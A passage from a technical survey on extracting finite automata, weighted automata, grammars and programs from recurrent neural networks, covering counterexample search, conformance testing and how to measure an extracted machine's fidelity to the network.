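The k-means machines are closer in size to the ten-state target, but for LSTMs this is not a good reason to prefer them, because their agreement with the network is only 74 per cent. Weiss and colleagues don't know why clustering does so much worse on LSTMs than on GRUs.

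### Brackets, and counterexamples that random strings miss

Testing random strings is a much simpler way to answer an equivalence query, and it works on small languages. With up to 1,000 samples per query, Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars in about ten seconds each. To find a case where sampling fails, they trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere in between. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. A DFA can recognise this language only up to a fixed nesting depth.

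With the partition-based search, L* learned one more level of nesting from nearly every counterexample, first (()), then ((())), and so on. The search found most of these counterexamples within ten seconds. Random sampling took 33 seconds to find its first nested example for the GRU and found no more before extraction stopped at 400 seconds. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random string of four symbols is (()) about once in 615,000 tries.

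| Network | Agreement, partition search | Agreement, random sampling | Depth, partition search | Depth, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

The agreement figures were measured on the networks' training strings, so they overstate how well the weaker machines perform. A machine that miscounts at the third bracket still scores 87 per cent because much of the training set doesn't depend on deep nesting. The depth column is a better guide to what each machine captured.

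Near the end of the GRU extraction, the partition search returned an unbalanced string that the network accepted. L* built this error into its next machine, which no longer recognised balanced parentheses to any depth. The network had overfitted to the deeply nested strings in its training data, and random sampling didn't reveal the overfitting.

The length of a counterexample matters as well as the speed of finding it. In a later experiment, the team trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket. They turned it into a classifier by accepting a string only if the network assigned every symbol, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.01. Sampling strings from the network's predictions produced a counterexample in under a second, but it was 57 symbols long, and L* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out. The partition search found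 short counterexamples, and L* reached its 24th machine in 128 seconds.

### The email network

An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The second counterexample from the search, found in 1.6 seconds, was "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net".

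The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings. It assembled valid addresses from random parts, and made invalid strings partly by altering up to nine characters of a valid one. A perfect score on this test is evidence about the strings this generator tends to produce, which evidently seldom included anything like "25.net". A larger random test wouldn't have helped much, since there are about three billion six-symbol strings over this alphabet. In 400 seconds, a random sampler found no errors in the L* machine beyond the example the team had supplied. Clustering returned a machine that rejected every string.

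Although the network's errors were easy to find, extracting a DFA that described the network was difficult. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a machine with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. L* received another counterexample less than five seconds later and was still revising the machine when time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

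L* cannot tolerate noise, meaning scattered exceptions to a rule that the network mostly follows. It treats every answer as exact, so it has to add states for each exception, and each new state requires more membership queries. The team measured this effect on networks that had reached only 74 to 79 per cent accuracy on languages with ten letters and ten states. For LSTMs with 50 hidden units, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the machines' average size from 116 to 810 states but their agreement with the networks only from about 85 to 90 per cent. Finding a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Nearly all of the time went into revising the machine afterwards, so a better search for counterexamples wouldn't have helped.

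Such a machine accurately includes the network's exceptions. It is useless as an explanation, but its growth is a warning that the network has not learned the intended language exactly. One network in the 2018 experiments had learned, with perfect training and test scores, to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct machine for that language after 9.5 seconds. The search then ran for another 85 seconds before it found that the network also accepted "aca11". A one-minute limit would therefore have produced a small, correct machine for the language but missed the network's errors. When the team stopped the extraction at 400 seconds, the machine had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9 per cent of sampled strings.

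### Simpler cuts

Wickramasinghe and colleagues, at City St George's and the University of East Anglia, replaced the support vector machine with a flat cut. If the conflicting hidden vectors are h₁ and h₂, the boundary consists of the points x for which

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0

This is the hyperplane halfway between the two vectors, at right angles to the line that joins them. It requires no training, and extraction was significantly faster than with support vector machines. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region did not speed it up further, because the clustering took as much time as it saved.

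The team tried the method on 27 languages, using networks with 16 hidden units and a ten-second limit. For 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs, the extracted machine agreed with the network on every string of up to 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets, or up to ten for three-letter alphabets. The search for counterexamples uses strings of the same lengths, so these results don't show whether the agreement continues on longer strings. To save time, the search stops after more than ten refinements without a counterexample, or once it has gone more than five symbols beyond the length of the last counterexample, so it can't guarantee that the machine and the network match.

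The worst failure was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The LSTM was 99 per cent accurate, but the extracted machine agreed with it on only 68 per cent of strings. A DFA for this language needs 2⁵ = 32 states to track the last five symbols, and L* had reached 28 when time ran out. Extraction can therefore produce a poor machine from an accurate network because the rule needs many states.

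### Using only the outputs

L* does not use hidden states, so a method that also answers equivalence queries from outputs alone works on any network that someone can run. In 2018, Mayr and Yovine answered these queries by testing random strings, which supports a statistical claim about the error rate but tends to miss rare errors.

Conformance testing, a technique from software engineering, uses the proposed machine to choose better test strings than random sampling does. A typical test string has three parts: one that leads to a chosen state, a short middle part that explores from there, and an ending that distinguishes the machine's states. If the current machine handles brackets to depth two, a tester can reach its deepest state with `((`, try each of the 784 pairs of symbols, and finish with `))`. The pair `()` gives `((()))`, the counterexample that random sampling would hardly ever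 find. If the tester knew an upper limit on the number of states in the system, a long enough middle part would make the tests exhaustive. For a network, nobody knows a useful limit, and each extra symbol in the middle multiplies the number of tests by the size of the alphabet.

*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with other extraction methods. The approach found counterexamples to machines that the other methods produced, which is direct evidence that those methods can stop too soon.

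A similar method won the TAYSIR competition on extracting simple models from trained networks, some of them transformers. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report that much depended on the strength of the tests. For one network, an 18-state machine had an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on the competition's hidden test strings, but stronger testing found many counterexamples and the machine grew substantially. For another network, a 200-state machine was wrong on 0.12 per cent of strings and a 7,708-state machine on 0.075 per cent. Someone who only wants to read the machine would surely choose the smaller one in both cases.

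The team used L* on some networks and Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm (KV) on others. Both produce the same machine if the tests find every counterexample. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing. KV needs about one round per state, which makes it easy to stop at a chosen size when the network's behaviour doesn't fit any DFA.

The partition-based search is preferable when the hidden states are available and the strings that matter are rare, as with nested brackets. Conformance testing is the natural choice when an overseer can only run the network and see its outputs, or when the network has no fixed-size hidden state to partition. It is also worth running on a machine that the partition-based search has accepted, in case that search stopped too soon. For a small language over a few symbols, testing random strings may be enough.

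None of these choices helps when a network contains no compact machine. Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in one of the competition's networks. Learning continued practically without end, and stopping it later did not produce more accurate machines.

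## Choosing the kind of machine and keeping it small enough

A network can follow a short rule that no small DFA can express, such as the rule for balanced brackets. Other kinds of machine can track a count or nesting depth with numbers, grammar rules or program variables instead of separate states. These machines can be much smaller than a DFA, but software can usually prove less about them.

### How the number of states grows

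A DFA needs a separate state for every combination of facts that could affect a later output. The table leaves out the extra state for strings that have already broken the rule.

| What the DFA must remember | States needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A count from 0 to n | n + 1 | 9 for one kind of bracket to depth 8 |
| Open brackets of k kinds, to depth d | 1 + k + k² + … + k^d | 9,841 for three kinds to depth 8 |
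| The last m symbols from an alphabet of s | s^m | 2.5 billion for the last two words from 50,000 |
| Two independent facts with a and b possible values | a · b | 4 for two parities |

When an extraction keeps producing larger machines, the pattern of growth can suggest why. If each extra level of nesting adds about the same number of states, the network may be counting. If each level multiplies the number of states, the network may be tracking several kinds of bracket. The pattern is only a hint, because noise also makes machines grow, as it did for the email network.

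A large vocabulary can make a DFA hard to extract with L* and too large for a person to read, even when it has few states. A DFA with 1,000 states and a 50,000-word vocabulary has 50 million transitions. Each entry in the transition table identifies one of 1,000 states, which takes 10 bits, so the whole table fits in about 63 megabytes. A search that tests one hidden vector per region would need 50 million network steps, which is feasible. L* needs far more computation. Its table must have at least ten yes-or-no columns, because nine can distinguish only 512 rows, and filling it takes roughly 500 million membership queries, each on a whole string.

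Language models also output a probability for every possible next word, while a DFA only accepts or rejects. A cutoff can turn probabilities into yes or no, as it did for the network with three kinds of bracket, but the DFA then treats a probability of 0.02 the same as one of 0.9 if both fall on the same side of the cutoff.

### Weighted automata and the spectral method

A weighted automaton replaces the single current state with a vector that holds one number per state. Each symbol σ has a matrix M_σ, and reading the symbol multiplies the vector by that matrix. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, write the score of a string w = σ₁σ₂…σ_m as

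f(w) = α₀ᵀ · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ · … · M_σₘ · α_∞

where α₀ holds the starting weights and α_∞ turns the final vector into one number. A DFA is the special case in which the vector always has a single 1 and the rest are 0s.

A weighted automaton can count the 1s in a string of any length with only two states. Its vector starts as (1, 0). Reading a 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and reading a 1 multiplies it by M₁, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each 1 therefore turns (1, n) into (1, n + 1), and α_∞ picks out the second number, which is the count.

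The spectral method finds such a machine from a network's outputs using a Hankel matrix. This is the observation table of L* with numbers in place of yes and no. The entry in the row for prefix u and the column for suffix v is f(uv). For the counter, one corner of the matrix looks like this.

| Prefix | followed by nothing | by 1 | by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
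| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three rows differ, so L* would give each its own state. But the third row is twice the second minus the first, and every further row is also a linear combination of the first two, so the matrix has rank 2. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states the automaton can have. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) describes an extension to functions that output a vector, such as one score per class.

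Ayache and colleagues extract the automaton in four steps.

1. Sample some strings, and collect their prefixes and suffixes.
2. Run the network on every prefix followed by every suffix, which fills a block H of the Hankel matrix. For each symbol σ, do the same with σ inserted between prefix and suffix, which gives a block H_σ.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by one of lower rank, to write H ≈ PS, where P has r columns. The user chooses r, the number of states.
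4. Set M_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix. The row for the empty prefix and the column for the empty suffix give α₀ and α_∞ in the same way.

For the counter, we can use the empty string and 1 as both prefixes and suffixes. H then has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), and H₁ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3). With P = H and S the identity matrix, M₁ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 2). The vector starts at (0, 1) and moves to (1, 2), then (2, 3), and its first number is the count. This machine gives the same scores as the earlier one but has different states, and other factorisations of H would give still other states. Looking for meaning in the individual states of a spectral automaton is therefore unwise.

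Ayache and colleagues tested the method on networks with two GRU layers of up to 120 units. They used 48 synthetic problems with 4 to 23 symbols and two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled out in 33 characters and one of truck fuel readings coded as 18 symbols. On all but two of the synthetic problems, the automaton closely matched the network in perplexity, which measures how well a model's probabilities fit a set of strings. On about 70 per cent of them, it also scored above 0.8 out of 1 for ranking the most likely next symbols as the network did.

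An automaton can closely match a network's perplexity and still disagree with it seriously. On problem 34 the automaton's perplexity was within 0.2 per cent of the network's, but its best ranking score was 0.57, and it gave 41 per cent of the test strings a negative "probability". The method does not guarantee positive scores, so the team replaced negative ones with 10⁻³⁰. The perplexity measure weights each string by its probability, so errors on rare strings barely affect it, although an overseer may care most about those strings.

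The number of queries also limits the method. With 800 prefixes and 800 suffixes, the blocks have about 22 million entries for an alphabet of 33 symbols and 32 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) use a weighted form of L* instead in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. A table is closed if every new row is a combination of existing rows, within some tolerance because a network's outputs are noisy. To look for counterexamples, they fit a regression that predicts the automaton's vector from the network's hidden state, and use it to steer the search away from regions already explored.

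Okudono and colleagues tested their regression-based extraction on LSTMs with two layers of 50 units, trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols. On outputs between 0 and 1, the typical error was about 0.02. Extraction with four symbols took between 5 and 19 minutes on average, depending on the settings and the training data, but with 15 symbols it often reached the limit of 10,000 seconds. In the largest setting, where the original automata had 20 states, the extracted ones had 38 on average. A plain breadth-first search did equally well in similar time when the training strings were random, and the regression helped mainly when the training data left out certain patterns. On a network that scored brackets by depth, the method recovered the structure only to depth one or two.

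### Real words

The main difficulty with natural language is that most words are rare. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extracts an automaton from an LSTM that sorts news titles into seven topics. The data contain 205,927 words with a vocabulary of 20,317, and the team estimates that the median word appears about twice.

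They ran the network on the training titles and recorded its seven topic probabilities after every word. They then used k-means to group these outputs, not the hidden states, into 40 clusters, which became the automaton's states. For each word, they counted how often it moved the network from one cluster to another and turned the counts into a matrix of probabilities. If a word never occurs in a state, its matrix has no row for that state. The 20,317 words would need 40 rows each, or 812,680 in total, and each occurrence of a word in the data can fill at most one, so at least three quarters of the rows are missing.

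The automaton's agreement with the network depends heavily on how those rows are filled. The team's own rule combines the guess that a word has the same effect as it does in similar states with the guess that it leaves the state unchanged. They then made the automaton more likely to stay in its current state after any word, and added artificial sentences with some words swapped for synonyms or blanked out. The table also covers a second LSTM, which labels comments as toxic or not.

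| Treatment of missing rows | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Every next state equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Guess from similar states, or stay | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with both additions | 84% | 94% |

Wei and colleagues calculated that the running time grows linearly with the amount of text and with the square of the number of states. The method therefore scales to large datasets, and both of these extractions took only minutes. But most of the news automaton's transitions began as guesses, so a proof about the machine would largely be about the guessing rule. The states are also questionable, because two half-read titles share a state when the network's top topic predictions for them are the same, even if the next word would change those predictions differently.

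Wei and colleagues also point out that words with similar matrices have similar effects on the network. Grouping such words could shrink the vocabulary before a second extraction, though only the matrices for frequent words are based on much evidence.

Another way to avoid a large vocabulary is to work letter by letter. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, extracted transducers, which are automata that write output as they read, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They trained small recurrent networks to predict each piece of output, with a penalty that encourages the hidden states to cluster. They then grouped the states into clusters and split any cluster with conflicting transitions. On nine of 22 languages, the extracted transducer's accuracy on new words came within five percentage points of that of a transducer built by hand, which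 takes an expert about forty hours. The gap was much larger for some languages, such as Tagalog, where the extracted transducer scored 38 per cent and the handmade one 78. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not fidelity to the network, and the team designed its networks for extraction.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

L* starts with one state and adds more, whereas state merging starts with a large machine that memorises a sample and shrinks it. Merrill and Tsilivis first build a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of every sampled string, marked with the network's decision on that prefix. They merge two states if the network makes the same decision on both prefixes and its hidden vectors for them point in nearly the same direction. They then apply standard minimisation to the merged machine.

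For the one-unit parity network, for example, all strings of up to two symbols give a tree with seven states. The direction of a one-unit vector is just its sign, so the four accepted prefixes (empty, 0, 00 and 11) merge into one state and the three rejected ones into another. This turns the tree's branches into loops and produces the Even and Odd machine, which handles strings of any length. Minimisation alone would produce a machine that accepts only strings from the sample.

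The user has to set a threshold for "nearly the same direction", but doesn't have to choose the number of states or answer equivalence queries. The theory behind the method assumes that every hidden unit is close to 1 or −1. Two such vectors of 100 units that differ in a single unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the threshold has to be above 0.98 to keep them apart. The test would fail on a network that stored a count in the length of its hidden vector, because cosine similarity ignores length. Merging can also leave a state with two transitions for the same symbol, which makes the machine nondeterministic. Converting it back to a DFA can, in the worst case, turn n states into 2^n.

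The method succeeded on all seven Tomita languages, with networks of 100 hidden units. Extraction was easier when training continued after a network reached perfect accuracy, because further training compressed its hidden states into fewer distinct groups. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's observation that states merge during training. It is unclear from these experiments how well the method would work with a large vocabulary, where most sampled sentences would add a long branch of their own to the tree.

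### Inputs that are numbers

Some networks read sensor values or other vectors, so their alphabet is effectively infinite. A lattice automaton deals with this by labelling each transition with a set of inputs. In the version used by Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, the label is a box, meaning an interval for each coordinate of the input. The user first divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes, and any two states have at most one transition per class in each direction. (Register automata, another option for infinite alphabets, can also store an input and compare it with later ones.)

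The extraction algorithm adapts the method of Merrill and Tsilivis. When an input falls into the same class as an existing transition, the algorithm widens that transition's box to include the input instead of adding a branch. If two recorded sequences pass through the same classes in the same order but the network treats them differently, the classes are too coarse and the user has to try finer ones.

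The team tested this on versions of the Tomita languages that use numbers, such as "no three negative numbers in a row". The extracted automata had one to four states and agreed with their networks on every test sequence. These languages depend on little more than the sign of each number, so two classes are enough. For a real network, finding the right classes may take most of the effort.

By construction, the automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. But Slimi and colleagues note that if the sample was too small, the automaton may reject other sequences the network accepts. It therefore isn't a sound abstraction, which would have to cover all of the network's behaviour.

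### Grammars for nested structure

A context-free grammar describes unlimited nesting with a few replacement rules. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb generate every string of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) recovers such rules from the sequence of DFAs that L* proposes. If a network has learned this language, L* might first propose a machine for ab, then one that also accepts aabb, then one that adds aaabbb. Each machine is the previous one with another copy of the same small pattern inserted where the a's end and the b's begin. The algorithm identifies the pattern and the insertion point, writes them as a rule, and converts the rules into a grammar. L* often produces a few faulty machines, so the algorithm tolerates some. In tests, it recovered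 several context-free languages from trained networks.

Yellin and Weiss note that recurrent networks get worse as nesting deepens, and they want a grammar that stays correct at any depth. Such a grammar describes the target language well but is a poor guide to the network's mistakes. For example, the GRU trained on balanced parentheses accepted an unbalanced string, and a clean grammar for balanced brackets would not show that error.

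### Programs

A program can keep several numbers in separate variables, while a DFA needs a state for every combination of their values. For example, a program can report the sum of the last five digits it has read using five variables, but a DFA with an output attached to each state needs 100,000 states.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns a recurrent network into Python code. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form, and records its hidden states. It then tries to interpret those states as integers or bits.

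For integers, MIPS looks for evenly spaced points. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they equal 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces each value with its k. The same idea works in several dimensions, where the points form a slanted grid. Once the states are integers, MIPS can write the network as a lookup table, and a symbolic search finds the shortest formula that fits the table.

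For bits, MIPS looks for 2^b clusters and tries every way of assigning bit patterns to them. A network that adds two binary numbers has four clusters, which stand for an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS found that the next output bit is the exclusive-or of the carry and the two input bits, and that the next carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1, which are the usual rules for binary addition. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. MIPS solved the parity of the last two and the last three bits but not the last four.

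The rewriting step makes the program easier to read. Without it, the program for the sum of the last five numbers starts with variables set to values like 198 and 483 and mixes them at every step. The rewritten program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The team had dropped any task that a network couldn't learn, so the networks for all 62 were perfect on their tests. The largest network needed 81 hidden units, and 16 of the tasks needed only one. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to noise, which puts a few wrong integers in the lookup table, and to networks that compute with continuous values. The unsolved tasks include balanced parentheses and finding the largest number so far. As with the transducers, the team trained the networks for the purpose, so the result is weak evidence about extracting programs from a large network that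 someone else trained. Researchers have also extracted programs from transformers built with discrete internal values.

### Which machine to choose

The table compares what each machine can express, what software can establish about it, and the largest cases on which extraction has worked.

| Machine | What it can express | What software can check | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Rules that need finite memory | Every reachable state; whether two machines are equivalent | 28 symbols, with brackets to depth 8; 500 hidden units with three symbols |
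| Transducer | Rewriting with finite memory | Every reachable state; equivalence, if deterministic | Letters and grammatical tags in 22 languages, with mixed accuracy (Ginn and colleagues) |
| Weighted automaton | Scores, probabilities and some counting | Whether two automata give identical scores, but not, in general, whether any string scores above a limit | 33 symbols and 120 units per layer (Ayache and colleagues); 20,317 words at 84% agreement (Wei and colleagues) |
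| Lattice automaton | Finite-memory rules over numbers | Every reachable state, with inputs treated as boxes | Seven toy languages, up to four states (Slimi and colleagues) |
| Context-free grammar | Unlimited nesting | Whether it generates any string that a given DFA forbids, but not, in general, whether two grammars are equivalent | Several small nested languages (Yellin and Weiss) |
| Program | Arithmetic on several variables | Individual properties, often with human help | 32 of 62 tasks, with networks of up to 81 hidden units (Michaud and colleagues) |

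An overseer who wants an exhaustive check should try a DFA first, and shrink its alphabet by grouping inputs before trying a more powerful kind of machine. For the payment assistant, the groups might be requests, approvals and payments, however they are worded. With 20 kinds of event instead of 50,000 words, a 1,000-state machine has 20,000 transitions instead of 50 million. This works only if the network treats all the inputs in a group alike, which needs testing.

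If the number of states keeps growing in a regular way, a grammar or a program may describe the network better. A program can sometimes be proved correct for inputs of any length. Michaud and colleagues did this for their extracted binary adder using Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, although they had to do part of the work by hand.

Weighted automata are the natural choice when probabilities matter. The restriction on what software can check is serious because it affects questions an overseer would ask, such as "does any string make this outcome more than 90 per cent likely?" In 2019, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used another extension of L* to learn a deterministic version, which avoids part of the problem by keeping a single current state and attaching next-symbol probabilities to it. A program can search this automaton's states as it would those of a DFA.

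None of these extractions reproduces a language model's next-word probabilities over a full vocabulary. The extraction with the largest vocabulary only classifies text into seven news topics.

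## Measuring whether the machine matches the network

Every agreement figure so far, from 84 per cent for news titles to 99.98 per cent for brackets, depends on the choice of test strings. A poor machine can score well on easy strings, and even one that scores well on hard strings may organise its states quite differently from the network.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Let N(w) be the network's output on a string w, and A(w) the machine's. Fidelity is the probability that they agree on a string drawn from some source D:

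fidelity = P(A(w) = N(w)), with w drawn from D

*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) expresses agreement between the machine and the network as one minus the probability that exactly one of them accepts a string drawn from a distribution D. A tester can estimate this by drawing strings from D and calculating the fraction on which the two match. Unlike measuring accuracy, this doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

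The accuracies of the network and the machine don't determine fidelity, which is how often the two agree. If each is right on 90 per cent of strings, they can agree on every string by making the same mistakes, or on only 80 per cent if they are never wrong on the same string.

The two accuracies can even move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues trained two networks of nine hidden units on the third and fourth Tomita grammars. Both networks classified every short test string correctly. The machines extracted from them classified 93 and 98 per cent correctly, which was also their fidelity, since the networks made no mistakes. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as length increased and the machines made fewer. Tracking only the machines' accuracy would have missed the networks' decline.

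Wang and colleagues suggest that the machines improved because longer strings are more likely to break the grammar's rule. The faulty machines rejected most of the strings that the correct ones rejected, so they did well on a test made up almost entirely of such strings.

### How the test strings change the score

The first Tomita grammar accepts only strings of 1s, so it accepts just one of the 32,768 binary strings of length 15. A machine that rejects everything therefore agrees with a perfect network on 99.997 per cent of them. On a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, the same machine scores 50 per cent. A tester should report agreement separately for strings that the network accepts and strings that it rejects.

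String length needs the same treatment. Half of all binary strings of up to 15 symbols have exactly 15, and fewer than one in 2,000 have four or fewer, so a uniform sample hardly tests short strings. Weiss and colleagues drew up to 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths and reported agreement for each length. If a machine lacks a transition needed to process a string, the tester should count that string as a disagreement. By this rule, the interval-partition machine that covered only 2 per cent of strings, and agreed with its LSTM on all of them, has a fidelity of 2 per cent.

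Random strings may also leave out the event that matters most. Mayr trained a network on action sequences from a shopping website, and it misclassified only one of 16,000 test sequences. Yet the network accepted a sequence in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the machines extracted from the network rejected this sequence. That is correct for the website but doesn't match the network, so an overseer who examined only one of these machines would have missed the network's fault.

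### What a random test can guarantee

Suppose the machine and the network disagree on more than a fraction e of the strings from some source. The chance that r independent strings all fail to reveal this is below (1 − e)^r, which is less than exp(−er). L* runs a new test for every machine it proposes, and each test is another chance for a bad machine to pass. Angluin's solution is to allow the i-th test a failure chance of d/2^i, so that the total over all tests is at most d. Setting exp(−er) equal to d/2^i gives the number of strings for the i-th test:

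r = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

With e = d = 0.01, the first test needs 100 × (4.605 + 0.693), or 530 strings, and the tenth needs 1,154. If the machine matches the network on every string in a test, the tester can be 99 per cent confident that the two disagree on at most 1 per cent of strings from that source.

This reveals very little about rare behaviour. If the network does something unexpected on one string in a million, 530 random strings miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^530, or 99.95 per cent. Lowering e to one in a million raises the number of strings in the first test to 5.3 million. That is practical for a small recurrent network but takes a lot of compute for a language model that writes long answers. No feasible random sample will find a behaviour that depends on one particular ten-word phrase. A directed search can do better, as *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural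 Networks* (2020) found for misclassified inputs, but only a proof covers every string.

The guarantee also applies only to strings from the same source as the test sample. Weiss and colleagues cite a network for writing out numbers, trained by Gorman and Sproat, that made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made occasional errors on a separate test of 240,000. If both sets had been independent samples from one source, the first result would imply an error rate below about 1.4 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the second test would contain about a third of an error on average. Perhaps the two sets differed, or the validation set influenced which version of the network the researchers kept.

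### Guarantees on trained networks

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, brought this kind of guarantee to extraction by using random tests as the equivalence queries of L*. L* may never finish on a network that no DFA matches, so their version stops at a maximum number of states or a maximum query length. The last machine may then have failed its test. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a weaker bound for this case. If the machine disagrees with the network on k of the r test strings, the bound on the true rate of disagreement rises from e to

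(re + ln C(r, k)) / (r − k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings from r. Five disagreements in 530 strings, an observed rate of 0.9 per cent, give a bound of about 6 per cent.

Mayr's thesis applied the method to five networks. For one that had learned a simple language perfectly, all 100 runs recovered the correct automaton. Results for poorly trained networks varied much more. Twenty runs on one such network, with e = d = 0.05 and only the random test strings changing between runs, produced 11 different machines with between 4 and 27 states. Every run hit the limit on query length, and every machine disagreed with the network on more than 5 per cent of the strings in separate tests. A single extracted machine can therefore look more definite than the evidence justifies.

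To check a rule, Mayr and colleagues later had L* learn the set of strings that the network accepts but the rule forbids instead. If L* finds any such string, the network certainly breaks the rule. If the learned set is empty and passes the random test, violations are probably rare among strings drawn the same way as the test strings.

This avoided false alarms in a network trained on the actions of a car's cruise control. Some machines extracted from the whole network accepted sequences that broke a rule about when braking may occur, but the network itself rejected all of those sequences. Testing two million random sequences per machine found no genuine violation. Learning the violations directly also found none, and took a few milliseconds with e = d = 0.01. The method also found a real fault in a network that screens computer logs. In a test on 33,600 logs, the network had never classified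 an anomalous log as normal, but L* soon found logs that the network classified as normal even though they contained message types absent from all normal training logs.

But a faulty network can easily pass a test on random strings. One network, trained on two kinds of brackets, was 99.6 per cent accurate. With e = d = 0.005, only one of five runs found a string that the network wrongly accepted, and it took about 90 seconds. The reported times imply that the other four runs cleared the network in about 0.03 seconds in total. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.5 per cent of test strings. A network that rejects nearly all random strings can hardly exceed that limit, even if it is wrong about every string it accepts.

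### How errors build up over a run

A machine may match the network at 99 per cent of individual steps and still fail to match it throughout a long run. If the errors are independent, the chance of matching all 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent. To match 90 per cent of 100-step runs completely, the machine needs to agree with the network at about 99.9 per cent of steps.

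Errors are rarely independent, and if they cluster in a few unusual inputs, more runs match from start to finish than if they were independent. The effect of an error also depends on the rule. In a parity machine, one wrong transition reverses every later answer until another wrong transition cancels it. With a 1 per cent chance of a wrong transition at each step, the machine is in the right state after 100 steps about 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The machine for "no 000 anywhere" usually returns to the right state at the next 1.

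A tester has to report whether the machine ran on its own or was reset to the network's current state before each step. With resets, the score measures single transitions, and errors can't build up. A test of how well the machine predicts or checks long runs should start the machine and the network at the beginning, give them the same input and record the first step at which they differ.

### Matching outputs without matching states

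Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an example in which a model can produce nearly perfect outputs without tracking the state. In their game, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the board, yet with 1,000 rows its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two different boards may allow exactly the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills in one of them.

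Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the underlying automaton completely if it correctly predicts which symbols can come next after every sequence, but nearly correct predictions guarantee much less. They therefore compare the longer continuations that a model allows. These should be the same after two sequences that lead to the same state and differ after two that lead to different states.

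They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their continuations had roads in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and the models' route planning failed when the team introduced detours. The study compares models with a known map, but the same tests work with an extracted machine instead of the map.

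Even these tests examine only outputs. An overseer who wants to raise an alarm when a running network enters a dangerous hidden state needs the machine's states to correspond to something inside the network. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) found that in well-trained recurrent networks, clusters of hidden vectors group those that belong to the same state of a known automaton. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the grouping in its later computation.

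A swap test can check the extracted states by intervening on the network. The tester runs the network on one string, replaces its hidden vector with one recorded from another string, and lets the network continue. If the extracted states are right, a replacement vector from the same state should change little, and one from a different state should change the output as the machine predicts.

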